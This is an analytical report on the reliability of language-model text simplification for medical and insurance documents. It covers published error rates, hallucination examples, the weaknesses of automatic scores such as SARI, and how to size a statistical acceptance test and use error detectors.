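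The best system of 2023 also produced one of the most alarming errors. It was given the first two sentences of an abstract about neck and shoulder pain in women who had recently given birth. The second sentence said only that 308 women had taken part and had a medical examination a month after delivery. The system simplified this correctly but then invented results, including that 61.4% of the women had such pain.

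Ondov and colleagues think the prompt caused this. It showed the model labeled pairs of original and simplified sentences, and the model apparently continued the pattern by writing another pair. The leftover labels would have made this invention easy to spot, but without them a reader would have had little reason to doubt a precise percentage in a fluent summary of a real study.

The high accuracy score does little to rule out other such cases, because graders checked only three sentences per abstract and an invention elsewhere would not have lowered the score. The organisers did not search all the outputs for hallucinations, so nobody knows how many more there were. They also warn that such errors become more dangerous as systems improve, because users learn to trust text that is nearly always right.

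Another of their baselines used Falcon-7B, a small open model, with the same one-word prompt as the Bard study. It scored 19.87 for accuracy and repeatedly mentioned 100 eyes when simplifying an abstract about eye surgery that contained no such number. A company therefore can't assume that any language model will perform like the best one. Both the model and the prompt differed from the best system's, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the poor performance.

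### The original misleads readers too

Supporters have a good reply to all of these objections: a reader who cannot follow the original may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025) had four patient volunteers read 30 radiology reports and GPT-4 summaries of them, and write down what they took to be the main point of each. Their answers agreed with a radiologist's in 60% of cases after they read the original report and in 74% after they read the summary. The summary brought the patient's answer closer to the radiologist's in 23% of cases and moved it further away in 6%.

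By that count, the summaries helped almost four times as often as they harmed. The study is very small, and the patients had read the original before the summary, which may have helped them. But comparing help (23%) with harm (6%) is the right approach, because a reviewer who looked only for errors in the summaries would have missed the help.

Physicians seem to reason in a similar way. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026), 20 physicians assessed ten reports that ChatGPT-4 had cut to 50 words. They judged the AI version potentially misleading in 10.5% of assessments, but better suited to patients than the original in 81%. Patients who did not know which version was which preferred the AI one in 63.3% of 2,965 comparisons.

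The people who need the most help may also benefit the most. In the San Francisco survey, respondents who rated their own English and health literacy as low gained the most, according to the trade-press article *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*. Providing only the original text protects readers from the model's errors, but it mainly disadvantages people who struggle to read that text.

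A weakness of this reply is that the two kinds of misunderstanding have different consequences. In the study by Sunshine and colleagues, patients lacked confidence in their understanding in 62% of responses after reading the original report. Someone who knows that a report is confusing has a reason to ask a doctor. After reading the summary, patients expressed confidence in 98% of responses, but about a quarter still missed the radiologist's main point, so nearly all of those who missed it were confident that they had understood.

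The radiologists in the study found no invented findings, but in 18% of their responses they reported that a summary had understated something significant, such as a blocked artery. The San Francisco volunteers said the AI summaries made them more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling a doctor the same day. Waiting saves time if the summary is right, but it could delay care if the summary understates a blocked artery.

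Giving readers both versions reduces this risk. In 67% of responses to Sunshine and colleagues, patients asked for both the report and the summary. Google's Simplify also offers both versions. The user selects a difficult passage on a web page and gets a simpler one without leaving the page. Readers choose to use the tool and can check the original at any time.

Studies from 2026 have begun to test models in conditions closer to ordinary use. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) tested three models on 320 reports, then ran a validation in a clinical setting with 800 patients, and found that all three made the reports more readable. At Emory University in Atlanta, researchers used GPT-5 to build a web application that explains patients' own imaging reports through summaries, clickable terms and videos. Patients reported understanding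 more, according to a blog post by RT Medical, a company that sells radiology software. Neither result includes a rate of harmful errors in live use.

The case for deployment is therefore strongest where the original is hard to read, the reader has no other help with it, and the reader can still consult it. A bank that puts a "plain version" button beside its mortgage terms meets all three conditions. An insurer that replaces the water damage clause with a model's version does not, because if the model drops the words "in writing", the customer can no longer find them in the original.

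## The case for testing the whole workflow

The bank and the insurer could use the same model and prompt, yet the same error would do much more harm at the insurer. People who hold the third view conclude that a company can only judge whether a particular workflow is ready, given its inputs, its checks and the consequences of an error, because a model is neither ready nor unready in itself.

On this view, published studies are a starting point. A hospital that wants to send patients simplified radiology reports can use the pooled estimate that 7.2% of such reports contain an error, but it still has to find out how many errors would reach its own patients.

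### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, is the fullest official statement of this view. It supplements the general framework of 2023, which NIST is revising. Both are voluntary.

An organisation that follows the Profile sets minimum performance thresholds and applies them in a formal "go/no-go" decision before deployment. It tests the system in conditions similar to real use, shows that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and confirms that the system can fail safely. It also plans how to halt the system if it proves too risky. If the model comes from a supplier, the organisation reassesses the risks of any use that the first tests did not cover.

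NIST warns organisations not to extrapolate from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". A model that passes a professional licensing exam, for instance, may still be unreliable in that profession. The warning also applies to a manager who tests a model on a dozen letters in a chat window and likes the results. NIST also admits that the tests available in 2024 could be inadequate or poorly matched to real use.

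*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more practical advice. It rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. The kit draws on a trial in which the AI Verify Foundation (2025) matched 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation ran the trial because most testing work concerned the safety of models, not the reliability of finished applications.

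US bank regulators apply the same principle to older kinds of statistical model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, warns that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, and that even an accurate model is risky if a bank misapplies it. It says banks should generally validate a model, including one from a vendor, before first using it. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI as too new, so it supports the third view only by analogy.

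These documents don't specify what error rate a company should accept in its simplified letters. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, offers a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own objectives. NIST has also outlined a proposed international standard on AI testing, but does not expect that draft to prescribe specific methods either. A company that follows this advice still has to work out its own acceptable error rate and decide how many outputs to read, both of which it can do with simple arithmetic.

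### An acceptance test

The guidance and the arithmetic together give a test with seven steps.

1. Fix the use and the harmful errors. An insurer that simplifies claim letters might count any change to a deadline, an amount, an obligation or an exclusion, and ignore clumsy wording.
2. Set the highest acceptable error rate before anyone sees a result.
3. Draw a random sample of real inputs, giving every recent letter the same chance of selection. The first 300 in a file may all come from one office or one month. Run the sample through the workflow exactly as it will operate, with the same model version, prompt and settings.
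4. Have people compare each output with its source, using the list from step 1.
5. Compute the upper bound, which is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result.
6. Deploy only if the upper bound is below the limit.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the checks or the kind of input.

The fourth step depends on careful judges. The Bard study's researchers accepted a reply that moved the Christmas crowds to the wrong days. If judges notice only 80% of harmful errors, an upper bound of 1% becomes 1.25% (1% / 0.8). A company can estimate the share its judges notice by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many they find. NIST wants people who did not build the system to run such exercises. IMDA accepts a second language model as a judge for large volumes, but wants human experts to check a sample of its decisions.

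The seventh step makes testing an ongoing task. IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after a significant change, such as a new model or prompt, and running a smaller set at scheduled reviews. Methods for monitoring a system between tests are less settled. In a March report based on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

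### Where the limit comes from

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. For a simplified text, a company can write this as an expected loss:

expected loss per output = error rate × share of errors not caught × cost per uncaught error

The company then decides how much it can afford to lose per output. A natural ceiling is the value of the plain version after running costs, since a workflow that loses more than this does more harm than good. Dividing that amount by the other two factors gives the limit:

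highest acceptable error rate = acceptable loss per output / (share not caught × cost per uncaught error)

The table works this out for two uses with invented figures.

| | Park reviews | Insurance letters |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable loss per output | £0.02 | £0.50 |
| Share of errors not caught | 100% | 50% |
| Average cost of an uncaught error | £0.10 | £500 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 20% | 0.2% |

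The park can tolerate one wrong review in five, but the insurer can tolerate only one wrong letter in 500, even though a plain letter is worth 25 times as much as a plain review and a human checker catches half the errors in the letters. Without the checker, the insurer's limit would fall to one in 1,000.

The insurer's figure assumes that the reviewer catches half the errors, which needs its own evidence. The insurer wouldn't need this assumption if it sampled letters after the review. The test would then count only the errors that remained, and the limit would be £0.50 / £500, or 0.1%. This tests the whole workflow more directly, but it requires reading more letters, because a lower limit needs a larger sample.

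Expected loss is also the same for one error costing £500,000 as for a thousand errors costing £500 each, although the single error might bankrupt a small firm. For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a fixed requirement that the application must meet whatever its average score. For the most serious cases, such as illegal content, the application must have no failures on the test set. IMDA acknowledges that an application can pass and still fail in rare cases later.

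If a company cannot put a price on errors, IMDA suggests comparing the application with human performance or with its previous version. An insurer replacing a copywriter could require the model to make no more errors than the copywriter does. The same judges would then have to review both the copywriter's letters and the model's.

### How many outputs to read

Suppose the judges read 300 simplified letters and find no harmful errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a workflow that gets one letter in 1,000 wrong will usually produce 300 good ones in a row.

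If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A company that finds no errors in 300 outputs can claim an error rate below 1%. It needs 3,000 error-free outputs to claim a rate below 0.1%.

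The park's limit is 20%, so it needs only about 15 clean reviews. The insurer needs 1,500 clean letters if it tests before the human review, or 3,000 if it tests after it.

A single error does not rule out deployment, but it raises the upper bound.

| Harmful errors found | 95% upper bound | Outputs needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
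| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 |

A good workflow can easily fail a test on a small sample. If the limit is 1% and the true error rate is 0.5%, the workflow should pass, but it has only a 22% chance of producing the 300 error-free outputs required. With a sample of 2,000, it could make up to 12 errors and still pass, which it would do about 79% of the time. A company that is confident in its workflow therefore has a reason to run the larger test.

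IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Even if the prompts were a random sample and no output had a fault, 30 prompts would support only the claim that the fault rate is below 10%. The limit would be 3% with 100 prompts and 1.5% with 200. IMDA chose these numbers to cover the relevant topics, and they are useful for finding faults, but they are too small to justify approving the insurer's letters.

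The same reasoning puts a range around the refusal rate in the Bard study, which was four in 2,497 replies, or 0.16%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04%, the rate at which four or more refusals would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 0.41%, the rate at which four or fewer would. In the full set of 42,654 reviews, Bard might therefore have refused roughly 19 to 175, and a company that assigned staff to handle the refusals would have to allow for the higher number. The interval assumes that the reviews Bard answered were typical of the rest, which the study does not establish.

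### What a random sample misses

The worst errors may come from inputs too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose one insurance letter in 2,000 concerns an old policy with unusual wording. A random sample of 300 letters has only a 14% chance of including one. The upper bound on the overall error rate still holds, because letters this rare add little to it, but a mistake in one could cost far more than the £500 average.

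Enlarging a random sample is an inefficient way to find these cases. If the failure rate is 0.01%, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. IMDA estimates roughly 10,000, but that many prompts would give only about a 63% chance.

It is cheaper to look for rare cases on purpose. The insurer can pull out every letter about an old policy and test those separately, with their own cost per error and limit. IMDA also recommends red teaming, in which testers probe an application for weaknesses. Red teaming can reveal a dangerous failure that random sampling would miss, but it can't show how often the failure will happen in normal use, so the insurer needs both methods.

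Errors can also cluster. Suppose the insurer writes its letters from 50 equally common templates, and the model always drops the deadline from one of them. If the testers pick ten templates and read 30 letters from each, they have an 80% chance of missing the bad template, and 300 clean letters will give them false confidence. If they draw 300 letters at random from all the letters, the chance of missing it is about 0.2%.

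When testers must use groups of similar texts, the rule of three makes the result look more certain than it is, so they need statistical methods that account for the grouping. In a February 2026 report, NIST applied one family of these methods, generalised linear mixed models, to benchmark results from 22 language models and found that these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Random sampling also can't protect the insurer from a cluster of errors that doesn't exist yet, such as one caused by a template it introduces next month, which is another reason to repeat the test after a change.

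### Who can afford the test

If a judge needs three minutes per letter, 300 letters take 15 hours and 1,500 take 75 hours, or about two working weeks. A large insurer can easily spare that time, but a small broker may not be able to.

Testing can take less work than it seems. The sample size depends on the limit, so a small firm with a low-risk use might read 15 outputs in under an hour. Bad workflows also tend to show errors early. If one output in ten is wrong, the first 30 have a 96% chance of including an error, and the firm can stop when it finds one and fix the prompt. A firm with only a hundred policy clauses can have someone read every one instead of sampling.

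Testing is still difficult for a small firm that sends thousands of letters in which an error would be expensive. IMDA advises companies with limited resources to test a suitable subset, but a subset supports a weaker claim. A broker that can read only 300 letters can't show an error rate below 0.2%, however good the model is. It would have to have someone read each letter before sending it, or do without the simplified version.

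### Who sets the limit

A company that designs its own test can also make it easy to pass. After seeing the result, it can raise the error limit or decide that leaving out a deadline doesn't count as a harmful error. It can also test several samples and report only the best. A workflow with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing 300 outputs without an error, but if the company draws ten separate samples of 300, the chance that at least one is error-free is about 40%.

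Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, points to a related warning in NIST's August draft about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A team that keeps adjusting its prompt until it finds no errors in one set of 300 letters has shown only that the prompt works on those letters, so it needs a fresh sample for the final test.

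IMDA wants companies to set thresholds before testing, but allows them to relax one afterwards if they document the evidence. Relaxing a threshold is reasonable when the workflow has changed. For example, if the insurer adds a second reviewer, fewer errors go uncaught, so the formula gives a higher limit. The test result alone is not grounds for a new limit.

Writing the limit down early protects customers only if the cost per error includes what they lose, and a company may have an interest in leaving that out. Suppose an insurer's simplified letter gives the wrong deadline and a customer loses a valid claim for £5,000. The insurer has saved £5,000. If it counts only its own losses, the error will count as a gain in the formula, which will then permit any number of such errors. NIST suggests that organisations consult the affected communities when they decide which uses are unacceptable,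 but its guidance is voluntary.

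## How often simplified texts are wrong

Published error rates vary too much for a company planning an acceptance test to know even roughly what rate to expect. Alabed and colleagues estimated that 7.2% of simplified radiology reports contained an error of some kind and 0.9% a clinically significant one, while annotators who checked 2,659 simplified scientific sentences found something wrong with 69% of them. Differences between the models explain only part of this gap. The researchers also counted different faults, in texts of different lengths, and some counts include faults in the software around the model.

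### What counts as an error

The 69% comes from the SimpleText contest at CLEF, a European forum where research teams test their systems on shared tasks. For *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) had ten annotators label sentences from entries to the 2024 contest, using a scheme with 14 types of error in four groups.

| Group | Types | Example | Share of sentences |
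|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Random characters, broken syntax, self-contradiction, slips in punctuation or grammar, repetition | "1.2.3.4.5.6.7" after an otherwise sound sentence | 22.0% |
| Alignment | Wrong format, leftover or invented prompt text | A request to simplify another text follows the answer | 5.2% |
| Information | Contradicting the source, contradicting general knowledge, changing the topic | Researchers are "not at all interested" in driverless cars, when the source says they focus on them | 19.1% |
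| Simplification | Overgeneralisation, overspecification, loss of important content, material outside the task | Aspirin "reduces the risk of heart attack", when the source found this only in patients over 50 | 43.9% |

The shares add up to more than 69% because some sentences have errors from several groups. Fluency and alignment errors are mostly easy to see. Most hidden errors belong to the other two groups. Omission is the most common type of error, with important content lost in 19.6% of sentences. Annotators also found material outside the task in 15.7%, a contradiction of the source in 13.5% and overgeneralisation in 11.5%. Only 0.9% contained a claim that contradicted general knowledge but not the source.

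Vendeville and colleagues treat a text as a set of facts to formalise which facts a simplification must keep and which it can drop. S is the set of facts in the source, G is the set in the simplified text, and I is the set that is important for the intended reader.

- A fact in S and I but missing from G is a loss of important content.
- A fact in S but in neither I nor G is a legitimate cut.
- A new fact in G that is outside I is out of scope.
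- A new fact in both G and I is a useful clarification.

In the insurance clause about water damage, "in writing" belongs to I, so dropping it is an error. An annotator who thinks customers need only the gist would leave it out of I and count dropping it as a legitimate cut. In practice, annotators disagree a lot on such judgments. When five annotators labelled the same 104 sentences, they all agreed on whether a sentence contained any error for only 38.9% of them. Their agreement on information errors was 0.02, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

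The categories cause some of the disagreement. Vendeville and colleagues use the aspirin sentence to illustrate both overgeneralisation and loss of content. An older scheme by Devaraj and colleagues (2022) has just three types: insertions, deletions and substitutions. In the insurance clause, an invented helpline number would be an insertion, the loss of "in writing" a deletion, and "60 days" instead of "30 days" a substitution.

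The older scheme may suit an insurer's acceptance test better, because it is simple and separates additions from omissions. Judges can find additions by checking each statement in the simplified text against the source, but to find omissions they have to check that the simplified text keeps each important fact from the source.

### What the CLEF figures measure

Annotators found no error in 820 of the 2,659 sentences, or 30.8%, although Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) print 30.1% in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*. The other 69% had at least one fault under a strict scheme that counts anything from a row of stray full stops to a reversed finding. Vendeville and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labelled "errors" can be acceptable in a simplified text.

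*Overview of the CLEF 2024 SimpleText Task 3* (Ermakova, Laimé and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17 of 36 submissions contained spurious whole sentences for at least 10% of the inputs. In an extreme example from the paper, a system simplified an abstract about enlarging digital images and added that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems".

This figure comes from software that aligned each output with its source and flagged whole sentences that had no word in common with the source. Nobody read all the outputs. Ermakova and colleagues note that the software can flag helpful background information, and that unusual formatting can cause errors.

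Formatting probably explains one of the worst results. The software flagged 5,575 of 5,576 inputs in a submission that used DistilBERT, a small model that predates the chatbots. But on the contest's test set, that submission's outputs were only 3% longer than the sources and 95% similar to them in spelling, so they could not all contain an invented sentence. The software may have mistaken stray punctuation for sentences, since it counted three times as many sentences in the outputs as in the sources.

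The weak results also come from fewer than 17 independent systems. Six submissions came from one team, UZH Pandas, and two pairs of submissions have identical scores on every measure and are probably duplicates. Another submission was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, that produced spurious sentences for nearly every input. By contrast, all eight submissions that one team made with GPT-3.5 did so for about 1% of inputs.

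The UZH Pandas results show how much error rates can depend on the way a program handles a model's answer. With a simple prompt, the team's system produced spurious sentences for 3% of inputs. A version labelled "cot", which usually means that the prompt tells the model to reason step by step, produced them for 61%, and its outputs were 3.4 times as long as the sources. The most likely explanation is that the program saved the model's reasoning along with the simplified sentence.

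The data for the 2025 contest contain clearer cases of this fault. One sentence labeled "spurious" begins "Here's the simplified sentence", and another explains how the model handled difficult terms. These are format errors, like Bard's greetings, so 17 in 36 is a poor estimate of how often a good model invents content.

### Error counts for stronger models

Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, give a better idea of what a capable model does with a good prompt. For each of three collections of sentences, they tried 15 prompts, used the best one, and took 300 of GPT-4's outputs. Three annotators, all advanced learners of English, labelled the errors and spent 24 hours in meetings to settle their disagreements.

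GPT-4 made errors in 182 of its 900 outputs, or 20.2%. Control-T5, an older model trained specifically for simplification, made errors in 329, or 36.6%.

One error in five outputs would be too many for the insurer, but nearly half of GPT-4's 215 errors did not change the meaning. In 100 of them, the model replaced a word with a harder one, such as "sole" for "only" or "permitted" for "allowed". Another eight made the sentence structure harder to read. The remaining 107 were 83 changes of meaning, 14 vague references and 10 hallucinations. At most 107 of the 900 outputs, or 12%, therefore had an error that affected what the reader learned.

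Even that 12% includes some mild cases. The annotators' guidelines count replacing "enterprise" with "endeavor" as a change of meaning. In a more serious example from the guidelines, a club hires a famous Colombian trainer and then a second man, and the simplified version describes both as famous Colombians.

Human editors do not meet a strict standard for preserving meaning either. One of the three collections, Newsela, pairs news articles with simplified versions by professional editors, who cut a lot. Wu and Arase had people rate how well the simplified sentences preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 3. The editors' sentences averaged 1.67 and GPT-4's averaged 2.66. Counting every deviation from the source as an error would include cuts the editors made on purpose.

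A strict count can also produce very high rates for capable models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. Summaries are a different task, but a model that simplifies a medical text can easily broaden a claim in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes in how a text stated its results:

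- a finding about a specific or counted group becomes a statement about the whole category;
- the past tense becomes the present;
- a finding becomes a recommendation.

Suppose a trial report says, "The drug reduced pain in 61% of participants." Simplifying this to "The drug reduces pain" leaves out the share of participants and changes the past tense to the present. "Patients should take the drug" turns the finding into a recommendation.

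DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model, the texts and the prompt. Anthropic's Claude models ranged from −1 to 20%. A rate can be negative because it is the share of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the share of originals with one. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, which gives a rate of 45%.

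When ChatGPT-4o was told to avoid inaccuracies, the number of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80, so an operator can't assume that asking for accuracy will prevent them.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were justified, and they accept that many such claims are useful. If the evidence for a drug is strong, "reduces pain" is good plain English. Their rates measure how often summaries depart from the source, and only some of those departures would harm a reader. They also compared the models' summaries of medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts also had to be brief, so brevity alone doesn't explain why the models' conclusions were broader.

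Improvement has also been uneven. GPT-4 produced 10 hallucinations, compared with 43 from Control-T5. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. The newest models in their study date from early 2025.

A recent paper may use an older model. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (Muru and Barbu, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 15 Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.0 and LLaMA 3.3 wrote almost like native speakers and preserved meaning well, while the other three, including GPT-4.1, had notable problems with grammar or meaning.

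The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer outright mistakes than any of these. But an operator can't work out from the older counts how many fewer, or whether the new models still broaden claims.

### Sentences, documents and steps

Wu and Arase counted faulty sentences, while the radiology studies counted faulty reports. The two kinds of rate are not comparable, because a longer text has more chances to go wrong. If each sentence has an error with probability p, and errors occur independently, the chance that a document of n sentences contains at least one is

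1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With errors in 2% of sentences, a 15-sentence document has a 1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 26% chance of containing one.

| Sentences with an error | Letter of 5 sentences | Document of 15 sentences | Policy of 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 39% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 26% | 87% |

If every radiology report had 15 sentences, errors in 0.5% of sentences would produce the estimated 7.2% of reports with an error of any kind. An insurer whose limit is one wrong letter in 500 can accept only about one wrong sentence in 7,500 if its letters have 15 sentences.

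Real errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a term may get it wrong throughout a document. This concentrates the errors in fewer documents. In 1,000 documents of 15 sentences each, an error rate of 2% per sentence means 300 wrong sentences. These would affect only 20 documents if every sentence in a faulty document were wrong, but 300 if no document had more than one error, so the share of documents with errors could be anywhere from 2% to 30%. An operator should therefore count how many of the units it sends out contain errors, which for the insurer means counting letters.

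The CLEF results show a similar increase with length. The team with spurious content in about 1% of its GPT-3.5 simplifications of single sentences also simplified whole abstracts, and the software flagged nearly 4% of those. The true increase may be larger, because the software checked only the end of each simplified abstract.

Adding steps to a workflow makes an error more likely, just as adding sentences does. If a company simplifies a letter, translates it and then shortens it, and each step introduces an error into 2% of letters, about 5.9% of the final letters will contain an error. A later step can sometimes repair an earlier mistake, but only if it has access to the original or the mistake is obvious from the text.

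Muru and Barbu compared a single prompt with a chain of three prompts, which dealt in turn with difficult terms, sentence structure and pronouns. They also tried a longer chain that began by writing guidelines. The single prompt scored highest for all five models on BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure similarity in meaning. Muru and Barbu write in their discussion that the chains scored higher, but their printed scores show the reverse. The differences were small, and a similarity score is weak evidence of accuracy, but the scores don't suggest that extra steps preserved meaning better.

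### Why the standard score barely punishes additions

Counting errors by hand is slow, so researchers usually rank systems with automatic scores. The standard score for simplification is SARI, which runs from 0 to 100. It compares the output with the source and with one or more reference simplifications written by people. SARI is the average of three parts.

1. The keep part measures how well the source words that the system kept match those that the reference kept.
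2. The delete part is the share of the system's deletions that the reference also made.
3. The add part measures how well the system's new words match the new words in the reference.

The keep and add parts each combine precision (P) and recall (R) using the formula 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of the system's choices that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's choices that the system made.

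The source "The park was extremely busy from Christmas Day onwards" might have the reference "The park was very busy from Christmas Day", which keeps seven words, deletes "extremely" and "onwards", and adds "very". A system might write, "The park was very busy from Christmas Day but staff were rude." It keeps and deletes exactly the right words, so the keep and delete parts of the score are both 1. Of its five new words, only "very" is in the reference, so precision for the add part is 1/5. Recall is 1, because "very" was the only word to add. The add part is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 = 0.33, and the three parts average 0.78, which is a score of 78.

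| Output | Keep | Delete | Add | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The park was not very busy from Christmas Day." | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 89 |
| "The park was very busy from Christmas Day but staff were rude." | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 78 |
| "The park was packed from Christmas Day on." | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 53 |

The only faithful version gets the lowest score, because its writer chose "packed" where the reference has "very busy". The full SARI calculation, which also compares sequences of two, three and four words, gives the three outputs scores of about 80, 84 and 47, so both false versions still score higher. Using several references helps, since one may contain "packed", but the score still doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

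An invented sentence can lower only the add part, which makes up a third of the score. Even a sound simplification often has a low add part, because two good writers seldom choose the same new words, so an invented sentence can't reduce it much further.

The contest results support this. Of the two UZH Pandas submissions, the one with spurious sentences for 61% of inputs scored slightly higher on SARI (39.59) than the one with spurious sentences for 3% (39.28). *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1* (Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues, 2025) also reports a submission whose outputs were 12 times as long as the sources. It still scored 34.61, compared with 15.01 for copying the source unchanged and 42.65 for the best system.

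BLEU, an older score from machine translation, does fall when a system adds words, because it measures how much of the output appears in the reference. The 12-fold submission scored only 2.05. But rewording also lowers BLEU. The unchanged source scored 27.71, more than nearly every system that tried to simplify it.

These scores can even fall after careful editing. Im and Färber asked computer scientists to edit GPT-4o-mini's simplifications of research summaries while keeping necessary technical terms and the strength of each claim. When they compared 47 edited versions with the unedited ones, the unedited versions scored higher on BLEU and BERTScore, which they used to measure similarity to the source, and on a form of SARI that uses no references. Im and Färber warn against judging quality by this result, since an editor can reword a sentence heavily without changing its meaning.

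Overlap scores are still useful for comparing systems that differ greatly. SARI ranked GPT-4 above Control-T5 on two of Wu and Arase's three collections, in line with the human judgments. Wu and Arase also used SARI to choose between similar prompts, but it can mislead developers who do this. A prompt that makes the model add a sentence of invented advice to every letter may score no lower than one that doesn't.

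## Whether software can find the hidden errors

Scores such as SARI rank whole systems, so an operator can't use them to decide which letters to hold back. A detector is a program that examines each output, usually alongside its source, and flags the ones that look wrong, so it might help with that decision. If detectors work well, a company can tolerate a fairly high error rate, because it can correct or withhold whatever they flag.

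Suppose a model simplifies the insurance clause about water damage as "We will not pay for damage from leaking water unless you tell us within 60 days of finding the damage." The sentence reads well, but it gives the customer 60 days instead of 30 and omits "in writing".

### Four detectors and one wrong sentence

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. To detect errors, the operator enters the source as the first text and the simplified sentence as the second. Long sources have to be split up first. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) divides each source into overlapping 100-word passages and keeps the highest scores that any passage produces.

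The model may well detect that 60 conflicts with "thirty". In strict logic, though, the source supports the wrong sentence. The insurer pays only after written notice within 30 days, and anyone who has given such notice has also told the insurer within 60 days. A stricter condition always implies a looser one, so an entailment check should pass a simplification that drops part of a condition. Checking whether the simplified sentence supports the source would expose the missing "in writing", but it would also flag every detail that the operator wanted to cut. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that the researchers who first used entailment models to check summaries found that training on the standard collections of sentence pairs carried over poorly to the task.

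A question-answering check generates questions from the simplified text, answers each one from both texts and compares the answers. "How many days does the customer have?" gives 60 from one text and 30 from the other, which reveals the error. But the check generates no question about written notice, because the simplified text doesn't mention it.

A classifier learns from examples labelled sound or wrong. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 90,000 examples, most of them made by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct texts. A classifier is best at catching errors like those it was trained on, so one trained on policy wordings could learn that deadlines and forms of notice matter. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) describes a model of this kind for French insurance contracts. Its developers trained it to match human judgments of whether a simplified sentence keeps the legal meaning,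 because nobody had tested the existing measures against such judgments.

The fourth kind of detector is a second language model that acts as a judge. Marturi and Elwazzan gave their judge the source and the simplified sentence and asked for scores from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, overgeneralisation, contradiction and vagueness. A capable judge could find both errors in the insurance sentence, but an insurer would do well to have it check for omissions too.

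Software built to check numbers can still miss errors in them. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic checker of financial text with human labels on 50 samples. The checker found 98.9% of the blatant inventions but missed 46.6% of the errors in the size of a figure. In another category, it flagged nine sound outputs as wrong, eight of them because of faithful rewording. This is worrying for simplification, which consists mostly of faithful rewording.

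### What an F1 of 0.99 means

The SimpleText contest at CLEF tested detectors on simplified sentences in 2025. Teams had to label more than 3,300 sentences as spurious or sound, once with the source abstracts and once without. The best system scored an F1 of 0.99 with the sources, and several reached 0.95 without them. Vendeville and colleagues concluded that software can detect distorted information and overgeneration (material beyond the requested simplification) "with high accuracy, even without access to the original source text".

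F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged sentences that are spurious, with recall (R), the share of spurious sentences that are flagged. It uses the same formula as SARI, 2PR / (P + R). F1 doesn't count sound sentences that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so it depends heavily on how many sentences are spurious. In the test without sources, 3,006 of the 3,336 sentences (90.1%) were labeled spurious. A program that flags every sentence has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.901, so its F1 is 2 × 0.901 × 1 / 1.901 = 0.95, equal to the best score in that test.

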